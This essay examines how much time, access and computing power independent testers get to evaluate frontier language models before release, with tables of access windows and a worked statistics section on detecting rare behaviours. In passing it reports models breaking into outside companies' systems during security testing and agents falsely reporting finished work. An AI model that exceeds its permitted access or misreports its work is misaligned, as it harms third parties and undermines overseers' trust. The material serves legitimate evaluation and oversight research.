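# Release of language models before outside evaluation, and the time, computing power and skill that outside scrutiny needs

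## The 2021 argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. A handful of companies build the most capable models and decide when and in what form other people may use them. Outside scrutiny means testing by people independent of those companies, who look for ways a model could do harm and how to prevent it. How much they can do depends on their time before the model's public release, their computing power and skill, and how much of the model the company lets them see.

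Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, gave an early and compact account of why outsiders struggle. The authors, a team of 23 at the AI company DeepMind, catalogued 21 risks, from stereotyping to help with writing malicious code, and then turned to the question of who should deal with them. They answer it in section 3.3, a single paragraph. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

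1. Models pass from research to application in a short time, which makes it harder for third parties to anticipate and mitigate the risks.
2. Training a language model, or adapting one to a particular task, takes a high level of technical skill.
3. Training or adapting one also takes a great deal of computing power.
4. Only a few research groups and application developers have access to the "raw" models, so only a few researchers can assess the risks and start early on mitigation.

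The paper concludes from this that responsibility for the risks falls "significantly" on the organisations that develop the models. It adds that these organisations often build the applications as well. The numbered premises explain why outsiders can do little about the risks. A developer that also builds the application can do a lot, because it controls both the model and the product in which the harm would appear.

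### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

Take a text made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_T. A language model of the usual kind assigns the text a probability by multiplying one factor per word:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and training is the process of setting them. Weidinger and colleagues describe a training program that takes a batch of existing text, adjusts the parameters to make that text more probable, and repeats this a very large number of times.

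Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, trains a model on text from across the internet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and a developer might fine-tune one to refuse requests for help with weapons. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pre-training, though it can take a lot of human labour.

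Running a finished model, which is called inference, is simpler than training it and doesn't change its parameters. The model turns a prompt into probabilities for the next word, software picks one of the likelier words and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Weidinger and colleagues call training and adapting a model difficult and expensive, but their premises about skill and computing power do not mention running one. An outsider who types questions into a model and studies the answers neither trains nor adapts it, so even if both premises are true, they may have little bearing on some kinds of testing. They matter much more to someone who wants to try out a fix or find out what a model would do after a malicious user had fine-tuned it.

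Two more terms, checkpoint and system, are needed to specify what an outsider has tested. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one moment in training or fine-tuning. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between further training and tests until the results satisfy them. Someone who tests a model before release may therefore receive a checkpoint that the company keeps changing, and findings about it may not hold for the public version. A system is the larger product that developers build around a model before they sell it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing, whereas GPT-5 is a model. A filter in the system can hide a flaw that remains in the model.

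### What counts as deployment

The word "deployment" covers at least four arrangements, though it suggests a single event, the day a product goes on sale. The arrangements differ a good deal in what outsiders can do about them.

The earliest deployment is usually internal. *Internal deployment* means that a company makes a system available only within its own organisation, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this can be temporary or permanent. Internal use can still be risky. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that an internal research system might be able to run code on the company's servers or modify its production systems, which an external chatbot cannot do. According to the review in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), several legal frameworks appear to treat internal use as deployment, either because they explicitly mention "own use" or because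 they define deployment simply as use.

In a limited preview, selected customers or testers get the system first. Public release through a website or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests to the model) opens the system to everyone, but the parameters stay on the company's machines, so the company can still watch for misuse, patch the system or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Companies can move through these arrangements gradually. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues for doing so because a beta test or a restricted fine-tuning service lets a developer see how real people misuse a model while the developer can still fix it.

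The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes deployment, which means putting a finished system into use, from model release, which means letting others study, modify or build on a model. A company that keeps a model for its own staff to use has deployed it without releasing it.

The premise about time is less definite than it looks, because Weidinger and colleagues write of "transition times from research to application" without saying when the transition starts or ends. If it ends at public launch, that may be some months after the end of training. If it ends when the company's own engineers begin to use the model, it may be over before anyone outside has heard of the model. The access window, the time during which outside testers can use a model before its public release, is a more useful measure for those testers. Developers can make that window short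 even when the whole transition is long.

### Who tests, and what kind of test

Testers are usually classified by their tie to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes this as a spectrum of independence, in which first-party testers work in-house, second-party testers work under contract to the developer, and third-party testers are independent of it.

Weidinger and colleagues are themselves a first-party example, since all 23 gave DeepMind as an affiliation. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) presented their work on 8 December 2021 together with Gopher, DeepMind's new language model. That a developer's own staff made the claim that developers carry the responsibility probably counts slightly in its favour, because they were accepting a burden on their employer's behalf, but it also leaves their employer in charge.

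The standard example of a second party is OpenAI's red-teaming network, made up of outside experts whom the company recruits to attack its models. Weidinger and colleagues include a third-party case in their evidence. Abubakar Abid and two other researchers, none of them at OpenAI, tested the company's GPT-3 model on analogies and found that it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. They did not have to train or adapt anything, but they published in January 2021, about eight months after OpenAI had described the model.

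Government institutes are harder to classify. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) classes the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, as a second party, alongside OpenAI's network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats the institute's tests before release as third-party assessment. The two papers do not seem to disagree about any fact. The institute is not the developer's contractor, but it has relied on the developer's cooperation to see a model early. In the 2021 argument, "third parties" means people outside the organisation that built the model, which includes the institute.

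The kind of test matters as well as the tester:

- An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Abid's analogies are an example, and the result is a measurement, 23%.
- **Red teaming** is a deliberate search for failures. A red-teamer might spend a week rewording a request for weapon-making instructions until the model complies.
- An **audit** is a check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. An auditor might read a company's internal records and interview its staff to find out whether it followed its own published safety policy before a release. The standard can also be a law or the industry's best practice, as Brundage and colleagues note.

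Red teaming, evaluation and auditing place different demands on an outsider. Red teaming benefits from many people with varied backgrounds and plenty of time, because one successful attack proves that a flaw exists, while a week without success proves rather little. An evaluation needs a well-designed set of questions and enough runs to make the percentage meaningful. An auditor can do little without documents and interviews that only the company can supply. The 2021 paragraph treats "risk assessments" as one activity, but the obstacles it lists do not affect all three equally.

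### What the paragraph leaves open

Weidinger and colleagues cite no sources and give no figures in section 3.3. They do not state how long a typical transition took, what it cost to adapt a model, or how many groups had access to one. The closest they come to offering support is a page later, where they observe that research on how people interact with powerful conversational agents was sparse, partly because researchers had limited access to them. They also describe the work as a snapshot, begun in autumn 2020 and completed in summer 2021. The premises therefore rest on the testimony of people who worked inside one of the few laboratories concerned and were well placed to know. The premises were plausible at the time, but nobody had tested them.

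The premises can also fail separately. A company could give testers three months with a model but only let them use it through a chat window. It could also give all the model's parameters to a university that has no machine large enough to load them. Evidence for one premise is therefore not evidence for the others, and solving one problem may not help if another is the main obstacle.

The argument's conclusion also does not follow from its premises, because even if outsiders are badly placed to find and reduce risks, the developer may be too. Moving quickly from research to product leaves the developer's own safety staff less time as well, and they work for an organisation that wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on such teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule.

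If developers do carry most of the responsibility, two different policies could follow. Assessment could be left to developers because nobody else can manage it, or developers could be expected to give outsiders the time, access and computing power they need, because developers created the obstacles. Section 3.3 does not choose between these policies. Other parts of the paper are closer to the second. They call for mitigation work shared with civil society, policy-makers and affected communities, and state that no single research team could know every stereotype that might cause harm. DeepMind's companion paper on Gopher, in the passage that Import AI (2021) reproduced, likewise proposes that "many harms due to LMs may be better addressed downstream", through staged release and engagement with many stakeholders as well as technical work.

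Developers have stayed closer to the first policy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten major developers on what they disclosed and found that none had provided a third-party or externally reproducible assessment of how well its mitigations worked. The index covers only public information, so private assessments may have existed. Lawmakers have mostly made the same choice. Of the 136 provisions covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some provisions offering both. Researchers, by contrast, increasingly argue that evidence about a model is credible only if outsiders can examine it independently of the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) traces this growing body of work, which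 also finds that developers still decide who gets access.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that building such a system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. But independent evaluation as a whole still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) emphasises.

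## How long outside testers get before release

Since Weidinger and colleagues wrote, developers and testers have published enough dates to time parts of the move from research to application. The dates cover four different intervals, which people often confuse when they talk about "testing time".

### Four intervals

The interval closest to the 2021 wording is the time from a research result to a product, which was nine weeks in a recent case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against general release, as R&D World reported. On 9 June, the date of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic launched a successor. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that let Anthropic offer it to everyone.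 Outsiders thus had nine weeks' warning that a model this strong was coming, which is long enough to fix some vulnerable software, but few could test anything in the meantime. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times by late April without getting access.

A company's own staff can start using a model well before the public does. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped Anthropic's engineers complete large software migrations before release. Outsiders can rarely tell how long before release internal use began. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, had to guess when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its forecast allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days. If that assumption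 is about right, OpenAI's staff had such a model roughly four times as long as METR did.

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. It worked for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days before the launch. A tester may consider 28 days enough to measure a model, but six days is very little time to retrain one if the results are bad.

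Finally, the gap between releases determines how many models an evaluator has to test in a year. It does not directly limit any single test, because a tester can start on a new model before the previous one is out.

Some testers think it is a mistake to focus on the access window, because a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test during training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him as writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The window before release still matters a great deal for harms that need public access, such as a criminal using a chatbot.

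### The documented windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled by miclchen, covers much of the public record up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models covered, did the research, and a person spot-checked and corrected it. The figures therefore call for some caution, although nearly all of them come with a quotation from a system card or an evaluator's report.

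METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days (METR, 2026) and to Claude Opus 5.5 for the same period (METR, 2026). METR (2026) dates its observations of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before the model's release on 9 November, but its opening summary does not say how long it had access. The UK AI Security Institute had no time with Mythos 5.1, and Jones (2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

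Two other testers in the record are CAISI, the US government's testing body, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

| Model and release | Tester | First access before release | Time with the model, or time worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before | Not disclosed |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's red-teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) | Not disclosed for individuals |
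| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not disclosed | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not disclosed | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not disclosed | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks |
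| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Not disclosed | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute | Not disclosed | 3 working days |
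| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Not disclosed | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | About three weeks | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | METR | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | METR | Not disclosed | 10 business days |
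| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK institute | None | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | Not disclosed | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | METR | At least 47 days | Not disclosed |

The two figures for o3 may not conflict. OpenAI wrote only that the work "spanned 15 days", which would match METR's three weeks if OpenAI meant working days. If it meant calendar days, METR was counting nearly a week of work that OpenAI left out, perhaps preparation or writing. Differences of this size are common enough in the record that a change from, say, twelve days to fifteen is weak evidence of improvement.

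The seven months given for GPT-4 is the least reliable figure. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but miclchen found no statement of when each expert got the model or for how long. The GPT-4o figure is slightly more reliable because OpenAI wrote that red-teamers had access to "various snapshots" from early March to late June 2024. About two and a half months of that period came before the launch, though some red-teamers may have joined late or worked for only an afternoon.

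The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of systemic risks. Of the pre-release testing periods for METR and government testers that have a known start in 2024 or 2025, only METR's for GPT-5 reaches that length. If METR kept its access to the end, which is unclear, it had exactly 20 business days, from 10 July to the eve of release.

### Days on the calendar and days of work

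A week of access to a model allows less than a week of testing, because testers also have to connect the model to the test software, find out why some runs crash, check surprising results by hand and write up the findings. For Opus 4.5, CAISI described "a one-week window, which included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so it spent perhaps half the week attacking the model. Anthropic described its arrangement with outside testers for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". Apollo received its first Opus 4.6 checkpoint 12 days before launch, but has indicated that its testing window was shorter. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

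Rate limits shorten the useful time further. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach a cap on how much they can use it. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an idea of the quantities. METR ran its agents on 170 tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each attempt. One attempt at every task could therefore use

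170 × 32 million ≈ 5.4 billion tokens.

Over 14 days of continuous running, that comes to about 270,000 tokens a minute. A tester with half that rate limit would need 28 days for the same work, so a developer can in effect halve an access window by halving the rate limit. A record that counts only days would not show the change. The actual token requirement is lower, since many attempts finish early and METR saw little benefit beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. At 5 million tokens per attempt, the required rate falls to about 42,000 a minute. But METR would also want repeated attempts, which would raise the total.

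An evaluator can assess much more in ten business days when the developer gives it extra information, because it doesn't have to measure everything from scratch. However, it then has to take the developer's measurements on trust. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR based its assessment mainly on these and ran only a small number of tests itself.

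### Which version the testers had

When testers get a long window, they often have an early version of the model. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. In a later assessment, METR called the version of Mythos 5.2 it had examined "Model 3 Early". Anthropic had up to seven weeks after METR's observations to keep changing the model.

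How much this matters depends on how much the snapshots differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some snapshots did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports the same pattern. In both cases, Anthropic compiled the scores from all the snapshots so that its assessment would reflect the most capable version in each area. An outside tester with one snapshot cannot do this, and might have the one that is weakest in the area under test.

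A developer that wants testers to see exactly what it will release must wait until the model is finished, then either delay the launch or give testers little time. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version without the usual safeguards, but METR's report does not include the length of access. It seems best to give testers several weeks with an early checkpoint to build tests and find weak points, then a few days to rerun the important tests on the final model. Some testers already work partly in this way. For example, METR reviewed failed runs from an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to find broken tasks in its test suite, which would be broken for any checkpoint.

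### Whether the windows have shrunk

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The public record up to that point mostly supports the eight people. Outside experts had probably had months with GPT-4, and red-teamers had about ten weeks with GPT-4o before its launch. METR then had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. It also did most of its work on another company's model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a single week. However, the longer periods were for red-teaming, whereas METR mostly runs a fixed set of tasks, so part of the apparent fall could come from comparing two kinds of work.

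OpenAI's point about efficiency is fair for the fixed tasks. An automated test suite that takes two weeks can take two days if the developer provides enough computing power to run the tests in parallel. Automation does less to speed up the slower parts of the work. After a quick round of tests on Mythos 5, METR (2026) concluded that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

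Changes in testing time have been mixed since April 2025. METR's time rose to between two and three weeks for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5. It then had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and ten business days with each of two Anthropic models in the late summer of 2026. METR's windows have therefore been longer since the Financial Times article than in the months before it, but it is unclear whether the article had anything to do with this.

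By contrast, the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from less than a week with Sonnet 4.5 and eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6 and none before the release of Mythos 5.1. On 25 September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model within a month. Politics played a part by then, as the White House wanted an American review before the institute tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House had dropped its objection by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri,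 2026) describes the institute as having no legal power to demand a model. Without that power, it can lose all its testing time for reasons unrelated to how long testing takes.

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute had none, so an average or any other single figure for the model's access window would be misleading.

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not say which models they meant. Their complaint is consistent with the three working days the UK institute had with Opus 4.6, but not with the ten business days METR had a few weeks later. METR's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models released just before the article, omit the length of access. METR described its tests of Mythos 5 as a minimal set intended to give a quick upper bound, which suggests it was short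 of time.

The missing figures probably aren't missing at random. Companies give access voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. A tester given very little time has some reason to keep quiet about it, and the developer has even less reason to advertise it. Miclchen leaves out every model whose developer or tester gave no duration, and has entries for only three companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen published evaluations by METR. Three of them, on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), had no company involvement. METR does such evaluations after release, so it had no time with those models beforehand, although outsiders can keep testing them for as long as they like.

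Outside testers appear to have had much more time with OpenAI's models from 2022 to early 2024 than they have had since. There seems to have been no general trend since late 2024, as METR's position improved while the UK institute's got worse. Seven of the later documented periods were short, at about a week or less.

### What the pace of releases leaves room for

A window of 20 business days is about 28 calendar days. Whether that is long depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic's Opus line is a convenient example because its release dates are easy to establish. Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026) and AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* both give 16 April for Opus 4.7. Anthropic dates its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 to 28 May, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 to 24 July, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) to 22 September.

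| Release | Days since the previous Opus model | Share of the gap that 28 days would fill | Share that 14 days would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 | 38% | 19% |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 70 | 40% | 20% |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 57 | 49% | 25% |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | 60 | 47% | 23% |

A 28-day window takes up two thirds of a 42-day gap between releases. If Anthropic built its models strictly one after another, it would have had 14 days after releasing Opus 4.7 to finish Opus 4.8 and hand it over to outside testers. The window takes up just under half of a 60-day gap, which on the same assumption would have left the company 32 days. The ten business days that METR got, about 14 calendar days, would take up between a fifth and a third of each gap.

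A company can train its next model while outsiders test the current one, so a 28-day testing window is possible even when releases are 42 days apart. The window would delay each release but need not make releases less frequent, provided the testers find nothing that requires more work on the model. The main drawback for the developer is holding a finished model for some weeks while competitors release theirs.

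Anthropic has more than one line of models, so evaluators have less time between launches than the schedule of a single line suggests. Between Opus 4.7 in April and the 5.2 models in November, it also launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June (the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model), and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together on 1 September. Counting each pair as one launch, there were eight launches in 207 days, an average of one every 30 days. Four of the seven gaps are shorter than 28 days, and the shortest is 12 days.

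If one evaluator had been given 28 days before every launch after Opus 4.7, it would have been testing at least one Anthropic model on 162 out of 207 days, and two at once on 34 of them, not counting any models from OpenAI or Google. A small organisation could not do that with the same staff who have to design harder tests for the next generation.

Outside testers could skip some launches. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. If testers kept their full 28 days for the Mythos line, the gaps between launches would be long enough, at 84 days from Mythos 5 to 5.1 and 69 days from 5.1 to 5.2. But somebody has to decide in advance which models are minor, and only the developer has the evidence before release. A less capable model can also be less safe in other respects. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's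 alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

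## Why predicting risks takes time

Weidinger and colleagues argued that moving quickly from research to product makes it harder for outsiders to anticipate risks. Anticipating a risk can mean detecting something a model already does, estimating the upper limit of what more skilled users could do with it, or forecasting the harm it will cause once people use it.

Detection is the easiest task. A tester runs the model as it is and looks for a particular behaviour, such as reporting that a job is finished when it isn't. One clear case is enough, so a lucky tester can finish in an afternoon. A few days are usually enough to find behaviours that occur in at least one run in a hundred.

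To set an upper limit on what a model can do, a tester has to show that it would fail even in attempts nobody has made, with better prompts, better tools or further training. If a tester spends three days failing to get a working cyberattack out of a model, that is some evidence that the model can't produce one, but the failure may also reflect the tester's limited skill. A short testing period is enough to set a limit only when the model is clearly too weak, for example because it fails even easy versions of the task.

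A forecast of harm depends on who will use the model, which safeguards it will have and how attackers will adapt. Nobody knows much of this before release, and testers in a hurry mostly rely on past trends.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false negative" for a dangerous capability that testers miss. A false positive is an overestimate of what the model can do. Lack of time can cause both, but false negatives matter more before a launch because they may lead a developer to release the model.

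### The steps of an evaluation

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind the organisation's main test, in which an AI agent attempts software tasks that skilled people have also done. With the preparation and the write-up included, an evaluation of this kind has eight steps:

1. Set-up. For an unreleased model, METR arranges access controls and debugs an unfamiliar API. For an open-weight model it has to find a company that runs the model correctly and stores no data, because the tasks are private.
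2. Adapting the tasks. Testers repair tasks that no longer work and add harder ones as models improve. The tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report, so it has to keep building longer ones.
3. Elicitation. On a small set of practice tasks, METR chooses the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in a loop. It also corrects failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
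4. Runs. The agent attempts each task in the main set six times, which makes about 1,000 runs.
5. Reading transcripts. METR searches the records of the runs, by software and by hand, for cases where the agent broke the rules or ran out of tokens. Several people then review whatever the search flagged.
6. Reruns. The test software crashes, or a task turns out to be broken, and METR starts those runs again.
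7. Analysis. METR corrects the scores and fits a curve to them.
8. Write-up. This can include a wait for the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR says this typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about one day and people's work takes up nearly all the rest, so a developer that doubled METR's computing power would save it half a day.

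Charnock and colleagues count one to three weeks as a short time frame. Testers with that little time rely on existing resources such as public benchmarks, shared collections of prompts and basic red teaming. They usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build their own scaffolds, do more careful elicitation or rerun failed tests, so they often find only the obvious problems. The argument depends on the number of staff staying the same, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. It is based on published evaluations, earlier literature and conversations with experts, not on an experiment that gave two teams different amounts of time with the same model. It is consistent with METR's account of how testers spend their time.

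The steps that testers drop are the ones that catch false negatives. A crashed run looks like a failure by the model unless somebody investigates. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) gives an example from a public coding benchmark, on which GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. When Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, reran the test, the gap was 11.4 points. The transcripts showed that the newer model had run out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and that nobody had told either model about the time limit. On tasks where neither ran out of time, the newer model led by 7 points. That lead may be overstated, since the newer model might have failed some of the unfinished tasks even with more time. Still, someone who read only the scores would conclude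 that the newer model was weaker, which is probably wrong.

Transluce needed less than an hour for this, using Docent, its software for analysing transcripts. Automated searches can also miss important evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It had about 141,000 transcripts to check and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search them, and it reported three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence was therefore already in Anthropic's records when it released that model on 5 February, but nobody found it for about seven months.

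Automation has helped less with designing tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The newest models were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so an evaluation can presumably pass the bar without being useful. At that rate, models may soon save testers some design work, but in 2026 people still had to do it.

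### How many runs a rare behaviour takes

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and that each run is independent of the others. Write p for this rate, so p = 0.001. One run is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who manages 300 runs a day, which seems realistic given that METR's 1,000 runs take a day only when nothing breaks, gets these results:

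| Days | Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | Highest plausible rate if the tester sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 26% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 59% | 1 in 300 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb that statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who has seen nothing in n runs can ask how high the rate could be before such a clean record became very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

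p ≈ 3/n.

After ten days of runs without a dangerous event, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A product that handles a million tasks a day could still have up to 1,000 dangerous events daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million such runs, or 27 years at 300 a day. A tester with much more computing power could finish sooner, but this would still be an inefficient way to work.

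When time is short, it is often better to cut runs than elicitation, because elicitation can make the behaviour more common. If a red-teamer finds a kind of prompt that raises the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, one day of runs gives the same 95% chance of seeing the behaviour that ten days gave before. The search saves time overall if it takes less than nine days.

Real runs fit the formula imperfectly, mainly because they are not independent. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous behaviour may cluster in the same way. Suppose a tester runs 170 tasks six times each, for 1,020 runs in all. If the behaviour appears at random in one run in a thousand, the chance of seeing it is 64%. If it appears every time in one kind of situation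 in a thousand and never in the others, repeating a task adds nothing. The tester has then tried only 170 situations, so the chance falls to 16%, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 1 in 57 instead of 1 in 340. For finding rare behaviours, adding varied tasks helps more than repeating the same ones, but varied tasks take longer to build.

The formula also holds only if reviewers notice the behaviour whenever it occurs. If hurried reviewers catch only half the cases, the observable rate is 1 in 2,000, and the chance of finding at least one case in ten days of runs falls from 95% to 78%.

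Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access could partly make up for having fewer days to test. If testers can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can read off directly that it gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand times, instead of repeating the question 3,000 times to find out. This works well for one-word answers, but an agent can do the same damage through a vast number of different sequences of words and actions, and no tester can add up the probabilities of them all. Charnock and colleagues also expect that more information from the developer would help testers interpret their results faster, but warn that testers with little time are unlikely to get through much of it. Testers working at short notice can probably use a table of benchmark scores but not a thousand pages of internal reports.

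### Finding an upper bound

In June 2026 METR tried to get a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. If the model had failed nearly all of them, METR could have stopped there. But it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not say how much more the model could do. To find out, METR would have needed more hard tasks, already tested and ready to use.

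METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. The results also fitted the existing trend, and a little evidence from Anthropic supported this conclusion. The judgement is reasonable, but it is much weaker than an upper bound on the model's abilities, because better prompts or tools might remove the weaknesses METR saw.

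METR normally expresses its results as a time horizon. It fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

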